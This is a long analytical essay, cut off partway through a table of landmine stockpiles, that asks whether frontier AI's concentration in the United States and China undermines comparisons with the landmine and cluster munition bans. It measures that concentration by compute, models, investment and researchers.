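# Why the concentration of frontier AI in the United States and China weakens analogies with disarmament treaties

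## What is the argument, and how is concentration measured?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building them. Almost all of that work takes place in the United States and China. Some researchers, campaigners and politicians want an international treaty to limit this work, most of them because they fear superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If the United States and China will not sign, other states could write the treaty first and try to persuade them to join later.

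Some disarmament treaties have followed that order. In 1997 a coalition led by Canada concluded a ban on anti-personnel landmines. In 2008 a similar coalition led by Norway banned cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. More than a hundred states joined each ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both.

Whether a treaty could restrict frontier AI as disarmament treaties have restricted weapons depends partly on concentration, the degree to which a few states account for an activity. A state that signs a weapons ban gives up weapons it holds or might have bought, but most states have no frontier AI to give up.

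### Who draws the comparison

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) argue for going ahead with rules on autonomous weapons without the great powers. Their model is the Oslo Process, the separate talks on cluster munitions that states opened in 2007 because they were tired of vetoes in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Participants committed to a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no single state held a veto, and gave campaign groups a place beside governments. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since, but they credit the ban with making their use more damaging to a state's reputation. They base their hope for the absent powers on one claim, that "standards, once established, have a way of spreading". Human Rights Watch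 (2022) had already urged supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty to negotiate outside the CCW, with the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear weapon bans as models.

Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, revisits the landmine talks, which Canada launched in October 1996 after a consensus rule had stalled both existing forums. Campaign groups supplied field data on civilian casualties, commented on drafts and mobilized voters against reluctant governments, and public pressure moved France and Britain away from the American position. Kamnerdrat argues that a decade of campaigning against autonomous weapons has produced nothing similar because the harm still lies in the future, no major military power has broken ranks, and the campaigners disagree among themselves. The number of states building the technology is not part of this explanation.

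These authors all write about weapons. Among proposals to limit frontier AI itself, the closest to the landmine route comes from Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition of states, though he draws on a nuclear precedent. Most other proposals start with the United States, China or both. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also argues from nuclear non-proliferation, but wants the United States to go first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted an agreement whose Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China alone, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI gives priority to the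 same two states, followed by the European Union, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). One plan has middle powers (influential states other than these two) begin alone, but it relies much more on trade penalties than on example. The strict form of the comparison, in which states without the technology ban it and the leaders follow, is therefore more common in debates about military AI than in proposals for frontier AI.

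Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that AI governance can borrow red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels from nuclear arms control, but not its means of enforcement. A warhead programme needs rare materials and visible plants, whereas AI needs data, algorithms, talent and compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run models), all of which Amir regards as spread across the world economy.

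Amir's view that AI is too dispersed to control is nearly the reverse of the concentration argument, which holds that AI is in too few places for outsiders to matter. But Amir's main example doesn't really show dispersal. After Washington restricted chip exports, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones within a year. The capability moved to China, which is already one of the two states where frontier AI is concentrated.

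Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, raises a different objection, which would apply even if many states had frontier laboratories. He considers the arms control analogy "methodological, not strategic." Negotiators can learn from past agreements how to inspect and how much uncertainty to tolerate, but some of those agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. That basis might be missing for AI if the winner of a race could gain a lasting monopoly.

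### The argument in four steps

The argument from concentration runs as follows.

1. The landmine and cluster munition bans did much of their work through what their own parties stopped doing.
2. They could do so because many of those parties had been doing the regulated thing, that is, making, holding or using the weapon.
3. Almost all frontier AI work takes place in two states.
4. A treaty without those two states would therefore restrict little frontier AI work.

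Figures for cluster munitions support the opening claim. According to a 2022 count reported by Just Security, parties to the convention had destroyed 99 per cent of their stockpiles, or 1.5 million cluster munitions holding 178 million submunitions. Those weapons can no longer be used, whatever Russia does. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, describes the landmine ban as the first comprehensive prohibition of "a conventional weapon in widespread use". Williams shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the campaign and is not a neutral judge of its importance, but sceptics of the AI comparison also rely on landmines having been in widespread use.

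The inference from "almost all the work is in two states" to "a treaty without them restricts little" needs only arithmetic and an assumption about how treaties work, not the history of the two bans. The history matters because supporters of an AI treaty cite it as evidence. If the bans succeeded by eliminating their parties' own arsenals, their success is weak evidence for a treaty whose parties have no arsenals.

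People draw a strong and a weak conclusion from this. The strong one is that a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would be useless. The weak one is that such a treaty would have to work by some means other than its parties' own restraint. Only the weak conclusion follows from the four steps. The strong one also requires that no other means would work, and the cluster munition ban is some evidence against that. The United States never joined, yet Just Security finds that it has not used the weapon since 2003, apart from one attack in Yemen, and credits the stigma that the convention created. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium agrees that stigma restrained Washington, but cautions that this kind of norm-making developed after the Cold War, in a time of relative security and American dominance. A similar norm may therefore not restrain the United States and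 China in 2026, when they are rivals.

At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an unnamed policy adviser argued briefly from the premises to the weak conclusion. The adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks the chips to make such a statement count. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, the adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition of middle powers that would have the chips.

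Other routes exist in theory. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, calls it "tricky" for outsiders to slow AI down when so much of the development is American and Chinese, but lists some levers they still have, including export controls on Dutch chipmaking machines and regulation that cuts into the developers' foreign revenue. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could attach conditions to access to their markets. The hope that the leaders will join later looks less secure. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* cites the 2001 Council of Europe convention on cybercrime, which has 76 parties but not China, Russia or India. States generally want to take part in drafting, and dissatisfaction with the convention led to a new negotiation at the UN.

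### Parties and non-parties

A party is a state that is legally bound by a treaty, and any other state is a non-party. To become a party, a state usually has to ratify the treaty as well as sign it. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. At the time of a Just Security article, the cluster munition convention had 111 parties, and another 12 states had signed but not ratified it.

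Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty can impose a duty on a state that has not joined it only if that state accepts the duty in writing. States outside a treaty are still bound by their other treaties and by customary international law, the rules that arise when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. A treaty rule can become customary law and so bind states that never joined. But a state can exempt itself by objecting persistently while the rule is forming, and the International Court of Justice held in 1969 that the practice behind a new customary rule must include that of the states whose interests are specially affected. If the United States and China stayed outside a treaty on frontier AI, they would be the specially affected states.

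A treaty can set rules for how its parties treat outsiders. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have each party assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence in non-party states. It would also restrict the more powerful AI chips, and the means of making them, to parties. These duties all fall on the parties, so a non-party that kept training large models would lose access to those chips but would not have broken the treaty.

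Parties can also withdraw from a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains that the Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw as the treaty provides, with every party's consent, or, in narrow conditions, because circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks one likely case of such a change would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. He is writing about an agreement that includes China and the NATO states, with only weaker developers outside. If the United States and China were outside, non-signatories would already have that chance when the agreement was signed.

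### Three measures

Coverage is the share of a regulated activity that takes place in states bound by the treaty. Suppose five states make all the world's fireworks, with the shares in the table below, and C, D and E sign a treaty to limit production. Three of the five producers have joined, but coverage is 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 per cent. If a hundred states that make no fireworks also sign, coverage stays at 30 per cent.

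| State | Share of fireworks | Share of candles |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 65% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 15% | 5% |
| D | 10% | 5% |
| E | 5% | 5% |
| F, G and H | none | 5% each |
| **Two-state share** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Herfindahl index** | **0.285** | **0.44** |

Coverage limits how much the parties can achieve through restraint. If C, D and E halve their output, world output falls by 0.30 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. It falls by less if makers in A and B expand to supply those customers, an effect called leakage. If they replace a third of the lost fireworks, world output falls by 10 per cent.

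The two-state share is the combined share of the two states that do the most of an activity. For fireworks it is 40 + 30 = 70 per cent. Subtracting it from 100 per cent gives the highest coverage that a treaty without those two states can reach, even if every other state joins. This makes it the most direct measure for a treaty without the United States and China. If their combined share is 90 per cent, a treaty among all other states could cover at most a tenth of the activity.

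Its weakness is that it hides how the two states divide their portion. The candle trade in the table has the same two-state share as fireworks, but A alone makes 65 per cent of the candles. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, picks up the difference. To calculate it, take each state's share as a fraction, square it, and add the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

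For fireworks this gives 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.285, and for candles 0.4225 + 7 × 0.0025 = 0.44. The index reaches 1 when one state produces everything and falls to 1/n when n states have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives roughly the number of equal producers that would be just as concentrated, which is about 3.5 for fireworks and 2.3 for candles.

The difference matters once one of the two big producers is willing to sign. If everyone except A joins, coverage is 60 per cent for fireworks and 35 per cent for candles. But the index does not depend on who has signed, so it cannot replace coverage as a measure.

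### Four things to count

All three measures depend on what is counted. For most technologies, an analyst can count at least four things: the states that could use the technology if they chose to; the existing stock, such as weapons in depots or chips in data centres; current production; and the resulting harm, divided either by where it falls or by who causes it.

These measures can give very different results for one technology. Imagine a type of shell that forty states have the engineering capacity to make. Two of them hold 70 per cent of the world's stock, left over from an old war, but closed their factories years ago. Three other states make all the new shells, and nearly all the injuries happen in a small country that never made the shells. The two big holders are 5 per cent of the capable states, with 70 per cent of the stock and none of the production. A treaty that excluded those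 two states could end all current production and still leave most of the shells in their depots.

AI has the same ambiguity, which matters most for the word "production". It could mean training new models, which is overwhelmingly American and Chinese work, or making the chips. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. MIRI adds that two South Korean firms and one American firm dominate the market for the memory those chips need. Chip production is at least as concentrated as model training, but much of it is in states that might join a treaty written without the United States and China.

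A fair comparison between AI and an older ban has to use the same measure for both. The number of states that once stockpiled landmines should not be compared with the percentage of AI compute in two states, because the first is a count and the second is a share. The fireworks industry in the example above has five producers and a two-state share of 70 per cent, so the two measures give very different figures even for the same industry.

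## How concentrated is frontier AI in the United States and China, and will it last?

Compute is the easiest part of frontier AI to count, because chips are physical goods that firms buy, ship and install. Even so, China's share of the world total is about 10 per cent if analysts count chips by location, but about 5 per cent if they count them by owner.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

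In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the world's AI compute is located. These records are informative because almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging, one of the last steps in manufacture. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China's share is about 18 per cent when measured by number of chips instead of computing power, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news story on the same data. The average AI chip in China is therefore a little over half as powerful as the world average (10 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.56).

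By location, then, the two-state share is 72 + 10 = 82 per cent, and a treaty that every other state joined could cover at most 18 per cent of the world's AI compute. The Herfindahl index is lowest if the remaining 18 per cent is spread over so many states that their squares add almost nothing:

H ≥ 0.72² + 0.10² = 0.5184 + 0.01 ≈ 0.53

It can't be much higher either. If China is second, no other state holds more than 10 per cent, so the most lopsided split of the rest is 10 and 8, which gives about 0.545. In both cases compute is slightly more concentrated than if two states held half each.

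China's position looks different when measured by chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and Google alone owned about 25 per cent. Companies from the two countries therefore owned at least 76 per cent, not counting xAI, which had roughly another 3 per cent, or the smaller American cloud companies.

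The 10 per cent and 5 per cent figures differ for several reasons. The location figures run later, into 2026, and foreign companies own some of the chips in China. The ownership estimate also leaves out smuggled chips, some of which Chinese customs officers seem to record. All the Chinese figures are uncertain. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using an Epoch dataset of verified computing clusters, treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds because the coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

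Use is harder to measure. Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents chips in a Malaysian data centre from an American cloud company. Those chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. American export rules generally permit such rentals, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose, and Epoch AI doesn't count the rented chips as Chinese compute. Companies all over the world also rent chips in American data centres, so the two countries' combined share by use could be higher or lower than 82 per cent.

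The owners of the chips are often not the developers of frontier models either. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers rent the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. Much of the rest is used to rank social media posts and advertisements, generate images or serve smaller developers. A state's share of compute therefore indicates what developers there could train, but only roughly what they are training.

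A treaty's effect depends on which government can give orders to whom. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities linked to companies headquartered in a country from activities that take place on its soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, and Vietnamese territory hosts four. They add that neither link by itself establishes government control. In the Malaysian example, Malaysia could restrict the building, the United States could restrict the company, and China could restrict the laboratory. A treaty that included Malaysia would therefore bring those chips under some control even if neither the United States nor China joined.

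### Smuggled chips and the largest sites

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many into the country anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

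Epoch based this figure on two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each seems to trade, which gave a median of about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but each estimate depends heavily on a guess. The first assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the traffic, though anything from 10 to 80 per cent is plausible. It also relies heavily on two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which account for nearly nine tenths of the known cases.

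Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a likely sign of smuggling.

Adding the smuggled chips to the ownership figure would raise China's share from about 5 per cent to about 8 per cent, or to 13 per cent at the top of Epoch's range. The combined US and Chinese share would rise by the same few points if the chips had been counted as Malaysian or Singaporean, but wouldn't change if they had been counted as American.

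The gap is even wider among the largest sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts only three Chinese sites among the roughly 60 largest running or under construction in July 2026.

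Counting data centres gives a different and much less useful ranking. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China. This puts China behind Germany and Britain, which train almost no frontier models. The chapter cautions that the figures ignore the size of each site.

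### Models, laboratories and investment

The same chapter counts notable AI models, which Epoch AI selects by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being highly cited. For 2025 it lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong. Stanford HAI's web version of the chapter has higher totals, 59 American and 35 Chinese, probably because Epoch keeps adding models to its database and the printed chapter uses a snapshot from February 2026. The ratio of American to Chinese models is nearly the same in both versions.

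According to the chapter's figures, the United States and China made 80 of the 89 models credited to a named place, or 90 per cent. The Herfindahl index is about 0.43, lower than for compute, because China's share of models is much larger than its share of compute. These shares are approximate because a model with authors in two countries counts once for each.

OpenAI released the most notable models in 2025, with 19. Google had 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and LG AI Research each had 4. LG, in South Korea, is the only laboratory near the top of the list from outside the United States and China. Companies also do some of their work outside the country where they have their headquarters. The Index counts DeepMind under Google, but DeepMind is based in London, and Britain could regulate what its staff do there.

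A small model with a clever design can make the list of notable models without being at the frontier, so training compute is a better guide to the most expensive work. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The estimates are rough, especially for American models, because several leading companies no longer disclose how they train them. Errors would probably change the split between the two countries rather than reveal a third major one.

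Money is the most unequal measure. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Companies in California alone attracted $218 billion. These totals leave out government money and what companies spend from their own profits, so they understate spending in both countries, perhaps more so in China, where the state is a large investor. The AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI.

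### Researchers

Talent is less concentrated than compute, models or money. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the most careful count, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference. Forty-one per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. Three years earlier, 27 per cent worked in China and 46 per cent in the United States.

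The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives more exact shares. China's share rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent in 2025, while the United States' fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent. Their combined share barely changed, from 73.5 to 74.8 per cent. The lowest possible Herfindahl index for 2025 is 0.28, close to that of the imaginary fireworks trade and about half that of compute.

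Other counts also show China's rise. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites data from *The Economist* that put about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in China. The sources differ more on other countries. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) reports that hubs such as Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Japan are rapidly closing the gap in excellent research. The Carnegie study also reports gains in South Korea and Singapore, but in its figures declines in Europe and India nearly offset them.

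A broader definition makes talent look even more dispersed. The AI Index uses a dataset that identifies authors, inventors and developers from their papers, code and models. It lists 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The United States has about 42 per cent of the total for the 21 countries listed. The dataset leaves out China, so it cannot be used to calculate the combined American and Chinese share, but it includes some 300,000 people outside both countries.

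The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. More still arrive than leave, but the American pool has mostly stopped growing through immigration. Those already in the country tend to stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers who had studied in China and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company that makes the Kimi models.

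Conference papers are a weak proxy for the staff of frontier laboratories. A professor who publishes a theorem counts as much as an engineer who runs the training of a leading model, and the engineer may not publish at all, since the most capable laboratories now disclose the least. Information about laboratory staff comes from scattered lists. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an analysis in which 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university. It also mentions a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. The Hoover Institution found that over half of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers had never had an affiliation outside China.

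These lists show where people come from or trained, but a treaty would bind them according to where they work. The staff who build frontier models are almost certainly more concentrated by place of work than NeurIPS authors, because they work where the laboratories are. The conference figures are better evidence of who could staff a new laboratory elsewhere.

### One leading state or two?

The measures give quite similar two-state shares, but they divide those shares very differently.

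| Measure | United States | China | Two-state share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location, acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Compute by ownership, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | at least 76% | Epoch AI |
| Notable models, 2025 | 56% | 34% | 90% | Stanford HAI |
| NeurIPS authors by place of work, 2025 | 34% | 41% | 75% | Carnegie Endowment |

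The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. The rest of the world together has 18 per cent of the total, nearly twice China's share, so it is hard to justify speaking of two leading states in compute. A treaty joined by every state except the United States would cover at most 28 per cent of the world's compute, while one joined by every state except China could cover 90 per cent.

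China belongs in the pair because of how well its models perform. The Next Web, reporting on the AI Index, puts the American lead at under three percentage points in early 2026 and notes that the two countries' best models had traded first place several times since February 2025. The size of the lead depends on the test, since models that all score near the top of one test may still differ a lot on harder work. But no other measure of performance puts China nearly as far behind as the compute figures do.

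A country with a tenth of the compute can stay close to the leader partly because compute is used for much besides training a single leading model, including serving hundreds of millions of users, running many experiments and doing work unrelated to frontier AI. A follower also needs less compute than a leader because it already knows which methods work. The treaty that covers 90 per cent of compute would therefore leave out a group of laboratories whose models are a few months behind the best, even though it would miss only a tenth of the world's chips.

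Describing frontier AI as concentrated in the United States and China is accurate for frontier models and training but misleading for compute. The error matters only if one of the two countries is willing to sign a treaty.

### How quickly the shares could change

Most of the world's AI compute is new. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that steady rate, the last twelve months account for 1 − 1/2.5 = 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. A leader's older chips therefore do little to protect its position, and shares of compute depend mainly on who has been buying recently.

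If states other than the United States and China bought 30 per cent of all new AI compute for a year, their share of the total would rise from 18 per cent to about 25 per cent (0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 30), and the two-state share would fall to 75 per cent. The shares could therefore shift quickly, but recent purchases have moved them the other way. The American share of new compute was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, above its average of 72 per cent since 2022.

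#### Huawei and the export controls

China's share depends on Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, and on how many foreign chips it can get. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Because each Huawei chip is also much weaker, Huawei's expected output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. This compares performance on paper, and probably overstates Huawei's output because its software is less mature.

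The main limit on Huawei's AI chip output in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to each chip. If Huawei had only memory made in China, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028 would raise its output to only about 11 per cent. Later, as the memory shortage eases, the weakness of each chip becomes the main limit. China cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines, so its manufacturers can't pack transistors as densely as their rivals. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

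All of this assumes that the export controls hold, but the US government can change them at any time. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the H200, which has about the same raw computing speed as the H100 and more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published an analysis in favor of keeping the controls. According to its calculations, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

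Neither outcome would change the two-state share much. If the controls hold and the United States reaches 78 per cent of the total while China falls to 5, the two-state share would be 83 per cent, almost the same as today's 82, although the Herfindahl index would rise from 0.53 to 0.61. If large exports resume while chips are scarce, most of the chips going to China would probably be diverted from American orders, so China's share would grow mainly by reducing the American share. Huawei's prospects therefore matter for whether one state or two will dominate, but have little bearing on how much is left for other countries.

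#### Open-weight models and distillation

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, larger than Raschka's overall estimate of three months.

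For the price of the hardware to run it, a government in Nairobi or Lisbon can thus have a model nearly as good as those the leading laboratories were selling three to six months earlier. The share of the ability to use advanced AI held by the United States and China is therefore falling quickly, but their share of training isn't, since the best open-weight models are also Chinese and American. Other states can adapt these models far more cheaply than they could train their own from scratch, but they depend on a few companies continuing to publish. If the Chinese developers stopped, nobody could take back the models already downloaded, but everyone else would have to fall back on the American model, with its six-month lag.

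Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a common technique and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official says Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

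So far, distillation has made the split between the United States and China more even without changing their combined share of frontier AI. Laboratories in other countries could also use it, since it needs less compute than original training and only a customer's access to the stronger model. South Korean or European developers might get within a few months of the leaders this way, which would reduce the two countries' share of the total number of capable models. But developers that rely on distillation need others to keep building stronger models, and if the American laboratories stopped, they would have nothing better to copy.

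#### A joint project by other states

Other states could lower the two-state share most directly by building frontier AI themselves. The adviser in Ottawa wanted a coalition of middle powers with its own chips, and researchers and politicians in Europe have proposed a shared laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics centre near Geneva. The US government might welcome a milder version. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. New data centres in allied countries would lower the American share by location, but the American share by ownership would not fall if American cloud companies owned them.

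A joint laboratory could draw on existing researchers and chips. About a quarter of NeurIPS authors work outside the United States and China, and fewer researchers now leave for the United States. At the end of 2025, chips equivalent to about 3.6 million H100s were in other countries. This was 18 per cent of a world total of roughly 20 million, and twice what OpenAI was using. But those chips already had owners and customers, many of them American, and were scattered over dozens of countries.

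Cost is the bigger obstacle. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. European governments awarded a total of about $3.7 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026). Renting compute is expensive too. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

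The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $50 billion would buy some 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. If the world total reaches 50 million by the end of 2026, as growth of 2.5 times a year implies, a rough calculation suggests that installing these servers outside the United States and China would lower the two countries' combined share by location from 82 per cent to only about 78.

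The effect on frontier training would be much greater, because so few organisations do it. With 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the joint laboratory would have more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the coalition would have to keep buying chips or fall well behind again within a year or so.

Such a project would give the middle powers frontier AI of their own to restrict, just as many parties to the landmine and cluster munition bans had weapons of their own. But this is awkward for supporters of a treaty, because the middle powers would have to do more of the work that the treaty is meant to limit.

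## How widely were landmines and cluster munitions spread when they were banned?

More than half of the states that joined the landmine ban had stockpiles of mines to give up, and about three dozen had produced them.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty applies to antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes close. Mines that only a vehicle sets off remain legal. Each party must stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines as soon as it joins. It then has four years to destroy its stock and ten to clear its mined land. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions imposes similar duties.

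### Who made, owned and used landmines

The fullest records come from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the coalition that Williams coordinated. The ICBL wants the ban to succeed, but it takes most of its figures on parties' stocks from governments' own declarations. Its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) puts the number of states that have ever made antipersonnel mines at 51, although it names 52. Thirty-six of the 52 (69 per cent) joined the treaty, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Brazil and South Africa. Because the list covers all past production, some of the 36 had probably stopped making mines before anyone proposed a ban.

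According to ICBL, four more producers, the United States, Egypt, Israel and Nepal, stopped making mines without joining the treaty. ICBL still lists the other twelve as producers, but only four of them, Russia, India, South Korea and Myanmar, seem to be making or developing mines now. The remaining eight are China, Pakistan, Iran, North Korea, Vietnam, Cuba, Armenia and Singapore. Singapore's only known manufacturer had left the business by 2015, but ICBL keeps the country on the list because its government has not promised never to make mines again.

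Even more states have owned mines, about 126 of the 197 that ICBL tracks, or nearly two thirds. These include 94 parties that have declared that they destroyed all their mines, two parties that still have some to destroy (Ukraine and Greece), and as many as 30 non-parties that have held stocks. A few of the non-parties may have kept mines only for training.

Exporters are harder to count. At least nine states outside the treaty, including China, Russia and the United States, have at some point adopted a formal moratorium on exports. Cuba, Vietnam and Iran, also outside the treaty, say they have stopped exporting. These twelve do not include exporters that joined the treaty.

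There is no reliable count of users either, because many of the armies and rebel groups that laid mines kept no records. The number of places with mines gives a rough idea. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), reports that at least 65 states and other areas have confirmed or suspected antipersonnel mines. That figure includes homemade mines from recent wars and doesn't show which governments ordered mines to be laid, but it fits Williams's description of a weapon in widespread use.

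### Who holds the mines that remain

Of the six largest stocks today, only Ukraine's belongs to a party to the treaty.

| State | Antipersonnel mines in stock, ICBL figures |
|---|---|
| Russia | 26.5 million |
| Pakistan | about 6 million |
| India | 4–5 million |
| China | under 5 million |
| Ukraine (party) | 3.4 million |
| United States | 3 million |

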